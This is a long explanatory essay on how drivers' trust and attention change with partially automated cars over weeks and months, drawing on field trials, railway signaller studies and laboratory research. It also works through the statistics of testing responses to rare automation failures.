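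Newer evidence is less clear for takeovers that drivers initiate themselves. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), average speed at these takeovers was 23.66 metres per second the first time, lower the second time and 23.72 from the third time on. The paper interprets the dip as caution and the later rise as possible learning or growing confidence. This is weak evidence of learning, since the speed ended almost where it began. Drivers who choose when to take over are also not surprised by it, so there may be little first-failure effect to find.

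### How an average over ten failures hides the first

According to Zhang and colleagues, 92 of the 129 takeover studies tested the same people in more than one condition. An average from such a study can mix a few first responses with many practised ones. Sanchez (2006) objected in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* that research on reliability had concentrated on the error rate and almost completely ignored when errors occur. In his own analysis, he separated errors in the first half of a session, errors in the second half and errors throughout.

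Suppose two groups each meet ten silent failures. Group A's figures are close to those of Bahner's students who had received only a warning, while group B performs equally well on all ten.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at the first failure | 80% | 26% |
| Missed at each of the nine later failures | 20% | 26% |
| Average over all ten | 26% | 26% |

If each person had faced only one failure, group A would have missed three times as many as group B. An experimenter who reports only the average will conclude that the groups are equally good at catching failures.

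In general, if people miss a share *p*₁ of first failures and a share *p*₂ of later ones, the average over *n* failures is

*p*₂ + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*n*.

Averaging over many failures can hide a difference at the first one. If the miss rate is 60 percentage points higher at the first failure than at the other nine, the average over all ten rises by only six points. Similarly, if a driver takes one second longer to respond to the first takeover request than to the other nine, her average rises by a tenth of a second, which can be hard to detect given the differences between drivers.

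### Why a dangerous failure is usually a driver's first

The averaging problem would matter less if drivers also met ten dangerous failures each. In the previous section's example, 1,000 drivers each made 200 trips in a car that failed dangerously once in every 1,000 trips. They would meet about 200 such failures in total, and 181 of these would be a driver's first. In a laboratory where everyone meets ten failures, only one failure in ten is a participant's first.

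If dangerous failures occur at random and each driver meets *m* of them on average, the share that are someone's first is

(1 − e^(−*m*))/*m*.

The share is 91 percent with *m* = 0.2, as in the example, and 99.5 percent with *m* = 0.01. The rarer the failure, the more the outcome on the road depends on first responses. If the imagined drivers missed 80 percent of first failures and 20 percent of later ones, they would miss about 74 percent of all failures on the road and 26 percent in the laboratory. Real rates could be far from these figures, since the 80 percent comes from a few students watching a life-support system.

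Drivers get plenty of practice at ordinary takeovers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using partial automation on real roads, an average of about 45 each. It examines 6,206 of these in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6 percent of the cases where these drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off. Many were evidently watching closely enough to step in without being told.

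This practice probably makes drivers quicker at physically taking over, and it may teach them to judge a closing gap. Wang and Zhou found 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still approaching the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. So drivers often had to deal with a situation that kept getting worse after they took over.

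It is less clear that such experience prepares a driver for a different kind of failure. After correcting her car 250 times in heavy traffic, the commuter is no longer a beginner at supervising it. But if every correction was for a drift within the lane or a clumsy response to a car cutting in, she would still have no experience of the car failing to brake for a stationary vehicle. Bahner's students were in a similar position when they got their first wrong diagnosis after two missing alarms. Nobody has shown that drivers learn as narrowly as those students did, and a driver who has seen her car brake late may well suspect that it could fail to brake at all.

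A software update or a new car can also introduce failures the driver has never seen, so even an experienced driver may face a first failure again.

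## What happens to drivers' trust and attention over weeks and months?

In three American trials, researchers lent people cars with partial automation and filmed them on ordinary trips for four to eight weeks. Most of these drivers had little or no experience with such systems. The researchers found some increase in inattention in every trial, but they reported how much drivers trusted the car over time in only one.

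### Four weeks with a Volvo

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues from IIHS and MIT studied ten volunteers in a Volvo S90. The car's Pilot Assist system controls speed and keeps the car centred in its lane, but the driver is supposed to keep hold of the wheel. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel. Drivers became more likely to disengage the longer they used Pilot Assist.

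The corrected version of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged after a month as at the start. IIHS first announced that they were more than twice as likely, but the team later found errors in the video coding and recoded all of it. In the team's later figures, the odds of drivers taking both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on rose about tenfold between the first two weeks and the last two. The corrected version says drivers became 17 times as likely to do this over the month, but that seems to be a slip, because in the later figures 17 is the ratio of the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds in manual driving during the last two weeks.

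*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), the source of those figures, compared the original ten drivers (group A) with two new groups of ten and nine. The percentages below are the share of highway driving time that drivers spent on distractions that needed their eyes and hands, such as phones, food or grooming.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist analysed |
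|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 2.6 |
| B | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 3.0 |
| C | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 25.9 |

Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B. Group A handled their phones and let go of the wheel more often. Group B ate and groomed themselves more but used electronics less, and they kept at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time. Recording only whether drivers' hands were on the wheel would therefore have missed the increase in group B's distraction.

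Group A's 2.6 hours in the last column come to about 16 minutes per driver over the whole month, less than half the length of a typical takeover experiment. The true amount was probably higher, because the researchers analysed only clear video of highway driving above 25 mph. Still, group B's result for the last two weeks rests on about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist. Drivers were distracted for about nine of those minutes, so a few long distractions could have changed the result noticeably. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in odds runs from 0.96 to 11.2 times in group A and from 1.2 to 15.8 times in group B.

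Use of Pilot Assist also fell over the month, which could raise the average rate of distraction even if no driver became more distracted. If five cautious drivers are distracted 5 percent of the time and five others 25 percent, and all ten use the system equally, the average is 15 percent. If the cautious five then stop using it, the average rises to 25 percent. Reagan and colleagues suspect that something like this accentuated the pattern in the original trial, since some drivers used the system cautiously for a while and then decided against using it.

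Group C was highly distracted from the start and hardly changed, but it differed from the other groups. Its drivers had to commute at least 100 highway miles a week. Their training stressed the system's benefits, while the earlier groups heard more about its limits. Volvo had also updated the software twice by then, first to make lane centring cut out less often and later to make the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. Reagan says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that the team couldn't be sure the differences between groups came from the software.

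Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have made group C relax sooner. The amount of use supports this explanation, since drivers in group C averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with about ten minutes in group A. If people need about half an hour to get comfortable, group C could have finished adapting within days, and comparing two-week periods would have missed the change.

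### Learning when the reminder comes

For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent a Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Over a month, they together drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, about 870 miles each.

Autopilot monitored the wheel for slight turns to check that drivers were holding it. If it sensed none for a while, the central screen showed a small icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light. A driver could stop this first reminder by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it. Otherwise the car usually began to beep, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

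The drivers received 3,858 reminders, and 98 percent ended at the first stage. The table compares the first week with the last.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
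| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The drivers triggered more reminders but let fewer escalate. They put a hand back on the wheel no faster than in the first week, but they let go again about a second sooner once a reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people had learned the sequence and used the gaps in it to do other things.

The usual cause of reminders also changed. In the first week, most went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect, while by the fourth week most went to drivers with both hands off. The 26 percent rise in reminders therefore understates how much behaviour changed. In the video around first-stage reminders, the share of time with both hands off rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by nine.

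Drivers also spent nine percentage points more of their time looking away from both the road and the car's screen, and eight points less looking at the screen. The time they spent looking at the road must therefore have changed very little around reminders. The researchers examined only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, so we can't tell from their figures how attentive drivers were during the rest of a trip.

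Four drivers caused all 16 lockouts, and one of them caused 12. That driver had fewer lockouts over time and responded to them faster, which suggests the penalty worked. It is less clear whether the shift from long lapses to short ones made anyone safer. Longer lapses are more dangerous, but IIHS points out that short ones can become so frequent that the attention between them does little good.

These drivers received a reminder about every three miles, or every three minutes at 60 mph, which happens to match the rate of interventions in de Winter and colleagues' 2016 simulator experiments. Each driver received about 275 reminders on average, so it is not surprising that they learned the timing.

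### Six to eight weeks in Utah

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, gave each of 30 commuters one of five partially automated cars to drive to work for six to eight weeks. This is the most informative of the three trials because it combined surveys and video with road tests before and after.

Twenty participants completed all four surveys. Their average trust in the automation rose from 3.25 to 3.75 on a five-point scale. Their average agreement also rose, from 2.60 to 3.25, with the statement that they did more things unrelated to driving while the automation was on. Oddly, they also agreed more that they were totally focused on the road and on driving safely, with the average rising from 3.90 to 4.10. Perhaps they didn't think their other activities took their attention off the road, or perhaps they chose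 the answer that sounded responsible. Their reports of letting their thoughts wander did not change.

Drivers' trust before the trial hardly predicted the side activities (r = 0.07) or mind-wandering (r = 0) they reported at the end. With only about 30 people, the true correlation in either case could still be around 0.4. These figures also cover only initial trust, so a closer test would be whether the drivers whose trust grew most also became the most distracted.

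As a control for the video analysis, the researchers told participants not to use the automation on one random day each week, and compared that day with another in similar weather. When drivers were free to use the automation, they did so more than 70 percent of the time, and this stayed fairly steady. Warnings about inattention became more frequent over the weeks, but the rate varied widely between drivers, from almost none to nearly two a minute.

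Side activities also increased, whether the automation was on or off. Only listening to the radio was clearly more common with automation than on days when drivers had to drive manually. Texting was very rare in the first week and then fairly stable, so its apparent upward trend may mostly reflect drivers being cautious at first.

In the road tests, a researcher rode along while participants drove two stretches of highway with and without automation. The participants also had to respond to repeated signals. This is a standard way to measure how much attention driving demands, because people respond more slowly when it demands more. According to Strayer and colleagues, automated driving at first seemed to demand more attention than manual driving. After the weeks of commuting, automated driving demanded less attention than it had at first, but only on the easier highway. Recordings of brain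 activity didn't show the same pattern.

### Where the trials agree and where they conflict

New users seem to start out careful. During the first two weeks, groups A and B in the Volvo were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and the first road test in Utah gives similar evidence. Across the trials, drivers then seem to relax in some way. Warnings became more frequent in Utah, as did first-stage reminders in the Tesla, and distraction rose in groups A and B.

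The results conflict on whether automation causes the rise in distraction. In groups A and B, distraction rose far more with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. In group C, it rose significantly in manual driving and stayed flat with Pilot Assist. In the Utah study, it rose about equally with and without automation.

The control days in Utah, when participants had to drive manually, may explain part of the conflict. Participants used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks, and they probably used their phones less then too. When Strayer and colleagues compared automated driving with stretches that people had chosen to drive manually, they also found more texting and side activities with automation. Most of that difference disappeared when they compared automated driving with the control days. Reagan and colleagues had only freely chosen manual driving for comparison, so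 they may have overestimated how much Pilot Assist added to distraction. Such an overestimate doesn't easily explain why distraction grew in groups A and B, unless their drivers also became choosier about when to switch the system on.

The Utah study also included more driving. Its researchers coded 124 hours of automated driving, about four times the three Volvo groups' total, even though they coded only one day of automated driving a week. Their result therefore deserves more weight than that of groups A and B, though they combined data from several cars whose warnings worked differently.

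All the drivers knew cameras were recording them, which probably made them behave better, especially at first. A driver who forgets about the camera after a week will look like one who has grown complacent.

### How many failures these drivers met

None of the three teams counted failures, so the changes in attention can't be compared with a failure rate. The closest measure for the Volvos is the 0.7 percent of driving time when Pilot Assist was on but inactive, which drivers could cause themselves. The Tesla researchers counted reminders, but the car issues those in response to the driver's behavior, and they don't mean that the automation has failed. In Utah, participants rated how surprised they were by how often the systems malfunctioned or shut off, and their ratings stayed near the middle of the scale.

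The Utah drivers must have experienced many small failures. Each probably spent ten hours or more with the automation on. If it needed correcting as often as AAA's cars did in heavy traffic, each driver would have stepped in dozens of times. Research on partial automation in cities suggests that encountering a system's limits brings drivers' trust into line with its abilities and keeps them monitoring it.

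No team describes a dangerous failure, which is unsurprising given how few miles were driven. If a car failed dangerously once every 100,000 miles, there was about an 11 percent chance that at least one of the 14 Tesla drivers would experience such a failure. The trials can therefore show how attentive drivers were when no dangerous failure occurred, but not what they would have done if one had. Reagan and colleagues cite one warning sign. In a 2023 study by Schwarz's team, people using partial automation turned to other tasks and then failed to recover from an unexpected failure, although they had been told to watch for one.

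### Repeated sessions and longer field studies

Repeated laboratory sessions are a cheaper way to look for slow changes, but the series rarely lasts long enough. Bailey and Scerbo's participants became worse at monitoring over three sessions, and Ayoub and colleagues' students watched driving videos on three days within a week. The students saw failures in every session, so they had no long period without failures to get used to.

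When drivers get a new car and new automation on the same day, researchers can't tell which of the two the drivers are getting used to, a problem the Tesla researchers acknowledge. Stapel, Happee and colleagues got around it by observing people on the road for three months, the first without support and the next two with partial automation available. The drivers used the automation for about 60 percent of their highway driving. A change in attention during those two months would be harder to attribute to the novelty of the car.

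MIT researchers have followed Tesla owners in their own cars for a year or more, according to Screenshot Media's *New MIT study confirms Tesla’s autopilot is indeed unsafe*. InsideEVs reports that they had data from about 500,000 miles on Autopilot and analysed glances around 290 occasions when drivers switched it off. Drivers looked away from the road more before switching it off than afterwards. But this comparison covers only the seconds around each switch-off, so it doesn't show whether the owners became less attentive during the year. It may also exaggerate the effect of Autopilot, because people often take over when they need to look at something ahead.

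Mueller and colleagues write that MIT researchers are now observing Tesla owners over longer periods to see whether behaviour has settled by the fourth week. The evidence on how the same drivers' attention changes over time is strongest for the first two months and limited after that.

### Signallers with years of experience

Some railway signallers have worked with one automated system for far longer than any of these drivers. On parts of the British railway, Automated Route Setting uses the timetable to choose routes for trains and decides which goes first when some are late. Signallers monitor it and step in when they would choose differently. Researchers observed 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of the system, at four control centres. They sat beside each signaller for 90 minutes, coded the signaller's activity every five seconds, and gave out a questionnaire with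 19 statements about the automation, one of which was that the signaller trusted it.

On average, the signallers spent 48 percent of their time just monitoring, but individuals ranged from 16 to 73 percent. They spent 22 percent on things unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper or making tea, with a range from 4 to 66 percent. Despite their long experience, they differed in how attentive they were, even at the same workstation and time of day. One signaller chose not to use the automation at all.

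Signallers who intervened less reported more trust in the system and a better understanding of it. But those who monitored a lot did not differ significantly from those who monitored little on any of the statements. Laboratory researchers usually find that trust depends most on how reliable and competent the automation is. In the control rooms, understanding of the system was most closely related to behaviour, perhaps because the automation was reliable enough that signallers' opinions of its reliability differed little.

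The sample was small. Comparing 19 statements across three kinds of behaviour takes 57 tests, about three of which would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. Trust may have led people to intervene less, or people who seldom intervened may have had fewer opportunities to see the system's faults.

The observers didn't count automation failures. Thirteen of the 24 sessions ran entirely smoothly, and only three had more serious problems, which were with the railway's infrastructure. But the signallers spent 9 percent of their time intervening, usually for about eight seconds at a time, which comes to roughly 60 interventions in 90 minutes. Their work was therefore closer to correcting an automated car in heavy traffic than to waiting months for a dangerous failure. Because the researchers observed each signaller only once or twice, the results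 can't show how the signallers' trust had developed over the years.

### Why more distraction need not mean more trust

A rise in distraction could reflect a rise in trust, but there are at least three other possible explanations, and they make different predictions. Reagan and colleagues interpreted the change in their first trial as a result of trust, describing it as one that came only after drivers had used the automation enough to trust it.

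| Explanation | Distraction in manual driving | Rated trust | What should reverse the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing trust | Stays the same | Rises, most of all in those who become most distracted | A failure that lowers trust |
| Comfort with the car or the cameras | Rises too | Need not change | A different car, or a reminder of the recording |
| Learning the alert timing | Stays the same | Need not change | A new interval between reminders |
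| Habit | May rise too | Need not change | Taking away the cue, such as a phone within reach |

The Tesla trial gives the best evidence that drivers learn the alert timing. Escalated warnings fell by 64 percent, whereas one would expect more of them, and longer lapses, if drivers had simply come to trust Autopilot more. The commuter could behave the same way without changing her opinion of the car. If she knows that a reminder comes after half a minute, she can read for 25 seconds, nudge the wheel and start reading again. In a car with a shorter interval, she would probably read in shorter bursts. But knowing the timing doesn't explain why she is willing to take her eyes off the road, and trust may well be part of the reason.

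Comfort fits the Utah trial better than trust does, since side activities there also increased without automation. It also fits group C's manual driving, but it can't explain groups A and B, where the increase was much larger with Pilot Assist. In those groups, trust is a more plausible cause, as is having less to do when the car steers itself.

In Utah, the same drivers' trust and reported side activities both rose over eight weeks, but two things that rise over the same period will appear connected even if neither affects the other. In an online survey, owners of partially automated cars gave high ratings both for their trust in the car's control of speed and distance (4.41 out of 5) and for how consistently they monitored it (4.34). They may have overstated their monitoring, but a person can think that a system works well and still watch it.

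None of these studies tested habit directly. A habit is triggered by a cue, such as a familiar straight stretch of road or the sound of a message, and people can act out of habit without considering whether to trust the car. A habit would therefore change slowly after the car makes a mistake. That could be why the commuter read a message the day after her car drifted towards a barrier, although she trusted the car much less by then.

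## Can laboratory results predict complacency that builds over months?

Researchers know little about how individual drivers' attention changes after the first two months, so claims about long-term complacency depend heavily on short experiments. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in their review that these experiments probably understate the problem. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and automation fails much less often in real use than in the laboratory, so people who supervise real automation should miss a larger share of its failures than participants do.

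### From rare failures to rarer ones

This argument assumes three things. The first is that rarity makes people worse at detecting failures when they supervise automation, not only at finding targets in pictures. The second is that detection keeps declining at failure rates far below any that experimenters have tried. The third is that nothing else about real work raises detection enough to cancel the decline.

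The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Bailey and Scerbo's participants monitored worse when the automation was more reliable, but the 1993 flight experiment found no significant difference between 12 and 42 automation failures an hour. The tasks also differ. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, people in traditional watch-keeping experiments look for signals that soon disappear, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Driving is in between, because a stationary vehicle ahead stays in view, but only until the car reaches it.

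The best support for the second premise comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches by its players and found that they detected the rarest items very poorly. The relationship was logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same amount.

A logarithmic decline has to flatten eventually, though, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's laboratory searches don't show where. In those searches, the rise in misses from 7 to 30 percent comes to about 13.5 percentage points for each tenfold drop in how often targets appeared. If that trend continued, people would miss 48 percent of targets that appeared once in 2,000 pictures and 98 percent of those that appeared once in ten million. At slightly lower frequencies, the predicted miss rate would exceed 100 percent.

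As failures become rarer, drivers' complacency may level off early, because people can respond to rarity only if they can notice it. Suppose one car fails dangerously once every 1,000 hours and another once every million. In the first 100 hours, about 90 percent of drivers of the first car and 99.99 percent of drivers of the second will see no dangerous failure. Nearly all of them will have had the same experience, so drivers of the second car have no reason to watch it less closely than drivers of the first watch theirs, unless they have read about its record.

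When failures are this rare, their rarity can affect a driver mainly through how long she has gone without one. Parasuraman and Manzey's argument then depends on how months of use without a failure affect people. Search experiments don't test this, because their participants learn within a single session how common the targets are.

### What participants cannot learn or feel

Real operators may also learn when their automation is likely to fail, which laboratory participants usually cannot. Experimenters usually schedule a fixed number of failures at random moments, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. Critics of this practice, some of whom use it themselves, report that people who work with automation in aviation and defence learn which conditions it handles badly and can often predict when they will need to step in.

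When a driver watches the road could greatly affect how many failures she catches. Suppose that 90 percent of a car's failures happen on 5 percent of the commute, where the lane markings have worn away. The driver watches closely for 20 percent of the commute and catches every failure that begins while she is watching. If she watches at random moments, she catches 20 percent of the failures. If she watches throughout the bad stretches and spreads the rest of her watching evenly over the other roads, she catches 92 percent.

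But she now watches only 16 percent of the time on the rest of her route, so she is slightly less likely than before to catch a failure that doesn't fit the pattern, such as the car not braking for a stationary vehicle on a well-marked road. Experience in the field therefore weakens Parasuraman and Manzey's argument only for familiar failures.

Farber raised another objection in a 1999 commentary, quoted by de Winter and colleagues, on the platoon experiment by de Waard and colleagues. Farber argued that real drivers' response would depend on their arousal and attention, and that there was "simply no rational basis for assuming any relationship" between arousal in the simulator and arousal on a real automated highway.

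De Winter and colleagues use this comment to support their suggestion that the usual takeover times of one to four seconds may be too optimistic, since short sessions give people little time to become drowsy. Their suggestion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from Farber's claim. If arousal in the simulator has no relationship to arousal on the road, simulator times could equally be too slow, because participants who know they can't be hurt may be sleepier than drivers surrounded by lorries.

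Farber's objection is hard to answer when a researcher wants to know how many seconds a driver will need, but it matters less when the researcher is comparing two displays. If drowsiness adds half a second to every response, the difference between the displays stays the same. The comparison is misleading only if drowsiness affects responses to one display more than the other. An alert participant might notice both a small icon and a loud alarm, while a sleepy driver notices only the alarm.

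Experiments also cover a narrow range of failures. Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that defining failure too narrowly limits what models of human performance can explain, and they use three aviation events to show what such a definition leaves out. In most experiments, a function stops or gives a wrong answer for no apparent reason. Few experiments include systemic failures like those in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the flight control software acted on false data. To catch such a failure early, an operator has to check both the automation's inputs and its actions. An operator might keep up one kind of checking for months and gradually abandon the other.

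Other researchers reply that Skraaning and Jamieson's categories overlap and that nobody has shown people respond differently to each. But the type of failure seems to matter in at least some cases, since Bahner and colleagues' students learned to catch missing alarms and then followed a wrong diagnosis.

### The lumberjack dispute

Debate over whether laboratory results apply to professionals has focused mostly on the *lumberjack effect*, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works. When it fails, performance suffers more than it would with less automation, because operators have lost track of the situation. For example, a navigation system that does more of a surgeon's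 work should make her faster and more accurate on most days, but she should perform worse when it makes a mistake than she would with a system that did less.

The evidence came from a meta-analysis of 18 studies, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that it lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) set out to fill this gap by studying licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three tested the plant's pressure relief system, guided through the procedure by software with four degrees of automation. In each scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the plant from losing coolant.

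The crews' awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect implies. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on their workload or on how well they dealt with the valve.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The software had kept working when the valve failed, and software that helps a crew manage faults may well help more when it does more. Jamieson and Skraaning had measured awareness by asking which readings were important, but a crew also needs to know their current values. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study had not measured routine performance, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference.

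In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion. They reanalysed the data with two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70).

Some critics accept the stuck valve as a realistic automation failure but point out that every crew faced one in all four scenarios. After the first scenario, the crews were probably expecting another fault. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that crews varied widely in whether and when they found the remedy, even in later scenarios. This shows that the problem stayed difficult, but a crew can expect a stuck valve and still struggle to deal with it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the crews would have responded after a long period without faults.

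A result can also be non-significant only because the experiment was too small. Some researchers recommend a *Bayes factor*, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis, and a common convention treats a factor above 10 as strong evidence.

Suppose that *n* crews each try two designs and the average difference between the designs is exactly zero. Measure differences in units of their standard deviation across crews, so that the average has a variance of 1/*n*. If the alternative hypothesis is that the true effect comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *τ*, the average has a variance of 1/*n* + *τ*² under that hypothesis. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect is the ratio of the two probability densities at zero, which simplifies to

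√(1 + *nτ*²).

With eight crews and *τ* = 0.5, the factor is only 1.7, even though the designs performed identically. Reaching 10 would take 396 crews. The factor also depends on the choice of alternative, since *τ* = 1 raises it to 3 for the same eight crews. Jamieson and Skraaning worry about this kind of subjectivity. The experiment is imaginary, but it shows how hard it is to establish that an effect is absent when experts are scarce.

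Neither side has shown whether the lumberjack effect holds for experts in complex work, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open. Both sides also rely on short-term evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the operators' complaints might reflect unfamiliarity with new automation. If so, the experiment shows how experienced people handle an unfamiliar system and is poor evidence about complacency that develops over months.

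### Neglect that reinforces itself

How neglect develops determines whether people become more complacent over months of use than over an hour. One possibility is that neglect reinforces itself. A commuter looks away from the road for two seconds and nothing happens, so the next time she looks away for three. Each harmless glance makes the next one seem safer, and she would learn otherwise only if the automation failed while she was looking away.

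A failure that begins while a driver is looking away can correct her complacency, and this happens much sooner in the laboratory. Suppose she looks away for five seconds once a minute. In a simulator where the automation fails 20 times an hour, a failure begins during one in 36 of these glances, or about once every 36 minutes. If a real car fails dangerously once every 1,000 hours, a failure begins during one glance in 720,000. If she drives for an hour each working day, that is about once every 48 years.

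Frequent scheduled failures therefore interrupt the process by which complacency builds up. Without failures the process could begin, but a driver would look away only 30 times in a half-hour session. Small failures on the road may not interrupt it much. At the rate AAA measured for hands-off cars in heavy traffic, a failure would begin while the driver was looking away about once every five hours. If she looks up and finds that the car has only drifted a little, she may conclude that looking away is safe.

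Other processes need different amounts of time.

| Process | What it requires | What a one-hour session can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom and fatigue | A long, uneventful stretch | A good deal, if little happens |
| Learning when reminders come | Dozens of reminders | Much of the learning, if they come every few minutes |
| Self-reinforcing neglect | Many lapses without consequences | The beginning, if the automation doesn't fail |
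| Habit | The same cue and action over many days | Very little, though people bring old habits with them |
| Loss of manual skill | Months with little practice | None |

In an hour, an experimenter can observe habits that people already have, such as reaching for a phone when it buzzes. But participants can't form a new habit that depends on one particular stretch of road in a single visit to a simulator.

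Loss of manual skill differs from complacency because it affects what a driver does after she notices a failure. A driver who is out of practice may see the hazard in time but then brake too late or steer too hard. A researcher who counted only crashes could mistake lost skill for complacency, and might recommend more reminders to watch the road when the driver needed practice.

### Direction, size, ranking and time course

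The direction of an effect is the safest thing to infer from laboratory results, because the inference requires only that the cause works the same way in the field and that nothing stronger opposes it. In mammography, for example, Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers in normal screening, where cancer is rare, than in a session where it was common, as laboratory searches had suggested they would. But the radiologists had been screening under those normal conditions long before the study began, so it doesn't show whether their detection was getting worse over time.

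The size of the effect was harder to predict. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the cancer rate in North American screening at three or four per 1,000 women. Radiologists missed 12 percent of cancers when half the cases had cancer. If their misses had risen by 13.5 percentage points for each tenfold drop in frequency, as in Wolfe and colleagues' searches, they would have missed about 41 percent in the clinic. They missed 30 percent, so the predicted increase of 29 points was about 60 percent larger than the actual increase of 18. Finding tools in a picture is a very different task from reading a mammogram, so a larger error would not have been surprising.

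For driving, researchers can't make even this rough check, because crash reports leave out the dangerous failures that drivers catch.

Designers often don't need to know the size of an effect if they know which of two designs is better. A laboratory ranking can be right even if the measured sizes are far off, provided that months of use don't change one design's results more than the other's. The Utah trial gives a reason for caution, because automated driving became less demanding with experience on one of the two highways. A single-session comparison with manual driving would partly have measured how unfamiliar the automation was.

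Learning could even reverse the ranking of two designs. Suppose one car reminds drivers to hold the wheel after exactly 30 seconds with their hands off it, and another does so after an unpredictable 20 to 60 seconds. In the first hour, the 30-second reminder might work better because it usually comes sooner. Once drivers know the timing, they can let go for 25 seconds at a time in the first car without triggering a reminder. Doing the same in the second car could trigger one, so that design might be better in the long run.

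The time course is the hardest thing to infer. Suppose that participants watch the road 80 percent of the time at the start of a half-hour session and 70 percent at the end. At least two curves fit these figures. In one, watching soon levels off:

80 − 11.6(1 − e^(−*t*/15)),

where *t* is the time in minutes. In the other, it keeps falling, but more and more slowly:

80 − 9.6 log₁₀(1 + *t*/3).

| Time with the automation | Levels off | Keeps falling |
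|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 72.7% | 72.5% |
| 30 minutes | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 hours | 68.4% | 57.9% |
| 100 hours | 68.4% | 48.3% |

No ordinary experiment could detect the difference of 0.2 percentage points at 15 minutes, yet after 100 hours the curves are 20 points apart.

The Tesla trial is some evidence against a curve that levels off within an hour or two. If the drivers spread their mileage evenly, each drove more than 200 miles with Autopilot in the first week, which takes several hours even at highway speed. If their behaviour had settled within an hour or two, the fourth week should have looked much like the first, but drivers had both hands off the wheel for much more of the time around first-stage reminders. However, they were also learning when the reminders came, and that kind of change may stop once they know the timing, so the trial doesn't show that attention keeps falling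 for a year.

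## How can a study test responses to rare failures?

Suppose that a partially automated car fails dangerously once every 1,000 hours on average. The chance that a one-hour session contains at least one failure is

1 − e^(−1/1,000) ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1 percent. A researcher who wants to observe 50 failures therefore needs about 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 participant-hours. At the $25 an hour that Avetisyan and colleagues paid their students, that would cost $1.25 million, and nearly everyone would go home without having seen a failure.

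Injected failures are much cheaper because every participant provides a response. The cost then depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who detect the failure in two groups, and *p̄* is the average of the two, each group needs about

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, which is the chance of finding a difference that really exists. To tell 50 percent detection from 30 percent, the researcher needs

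*n* = [1.96√0.48 + 0.84√0.46]² / 0.2² ≈ 93

people per group, or 186 in total. In one-hour sessions, that is 186 hours of testing, whereas waiting for 186 failures to happen by themselves would take 186,000. Smaller differences cost far more, and telling 50 percent from 40 would take 388 people per group.

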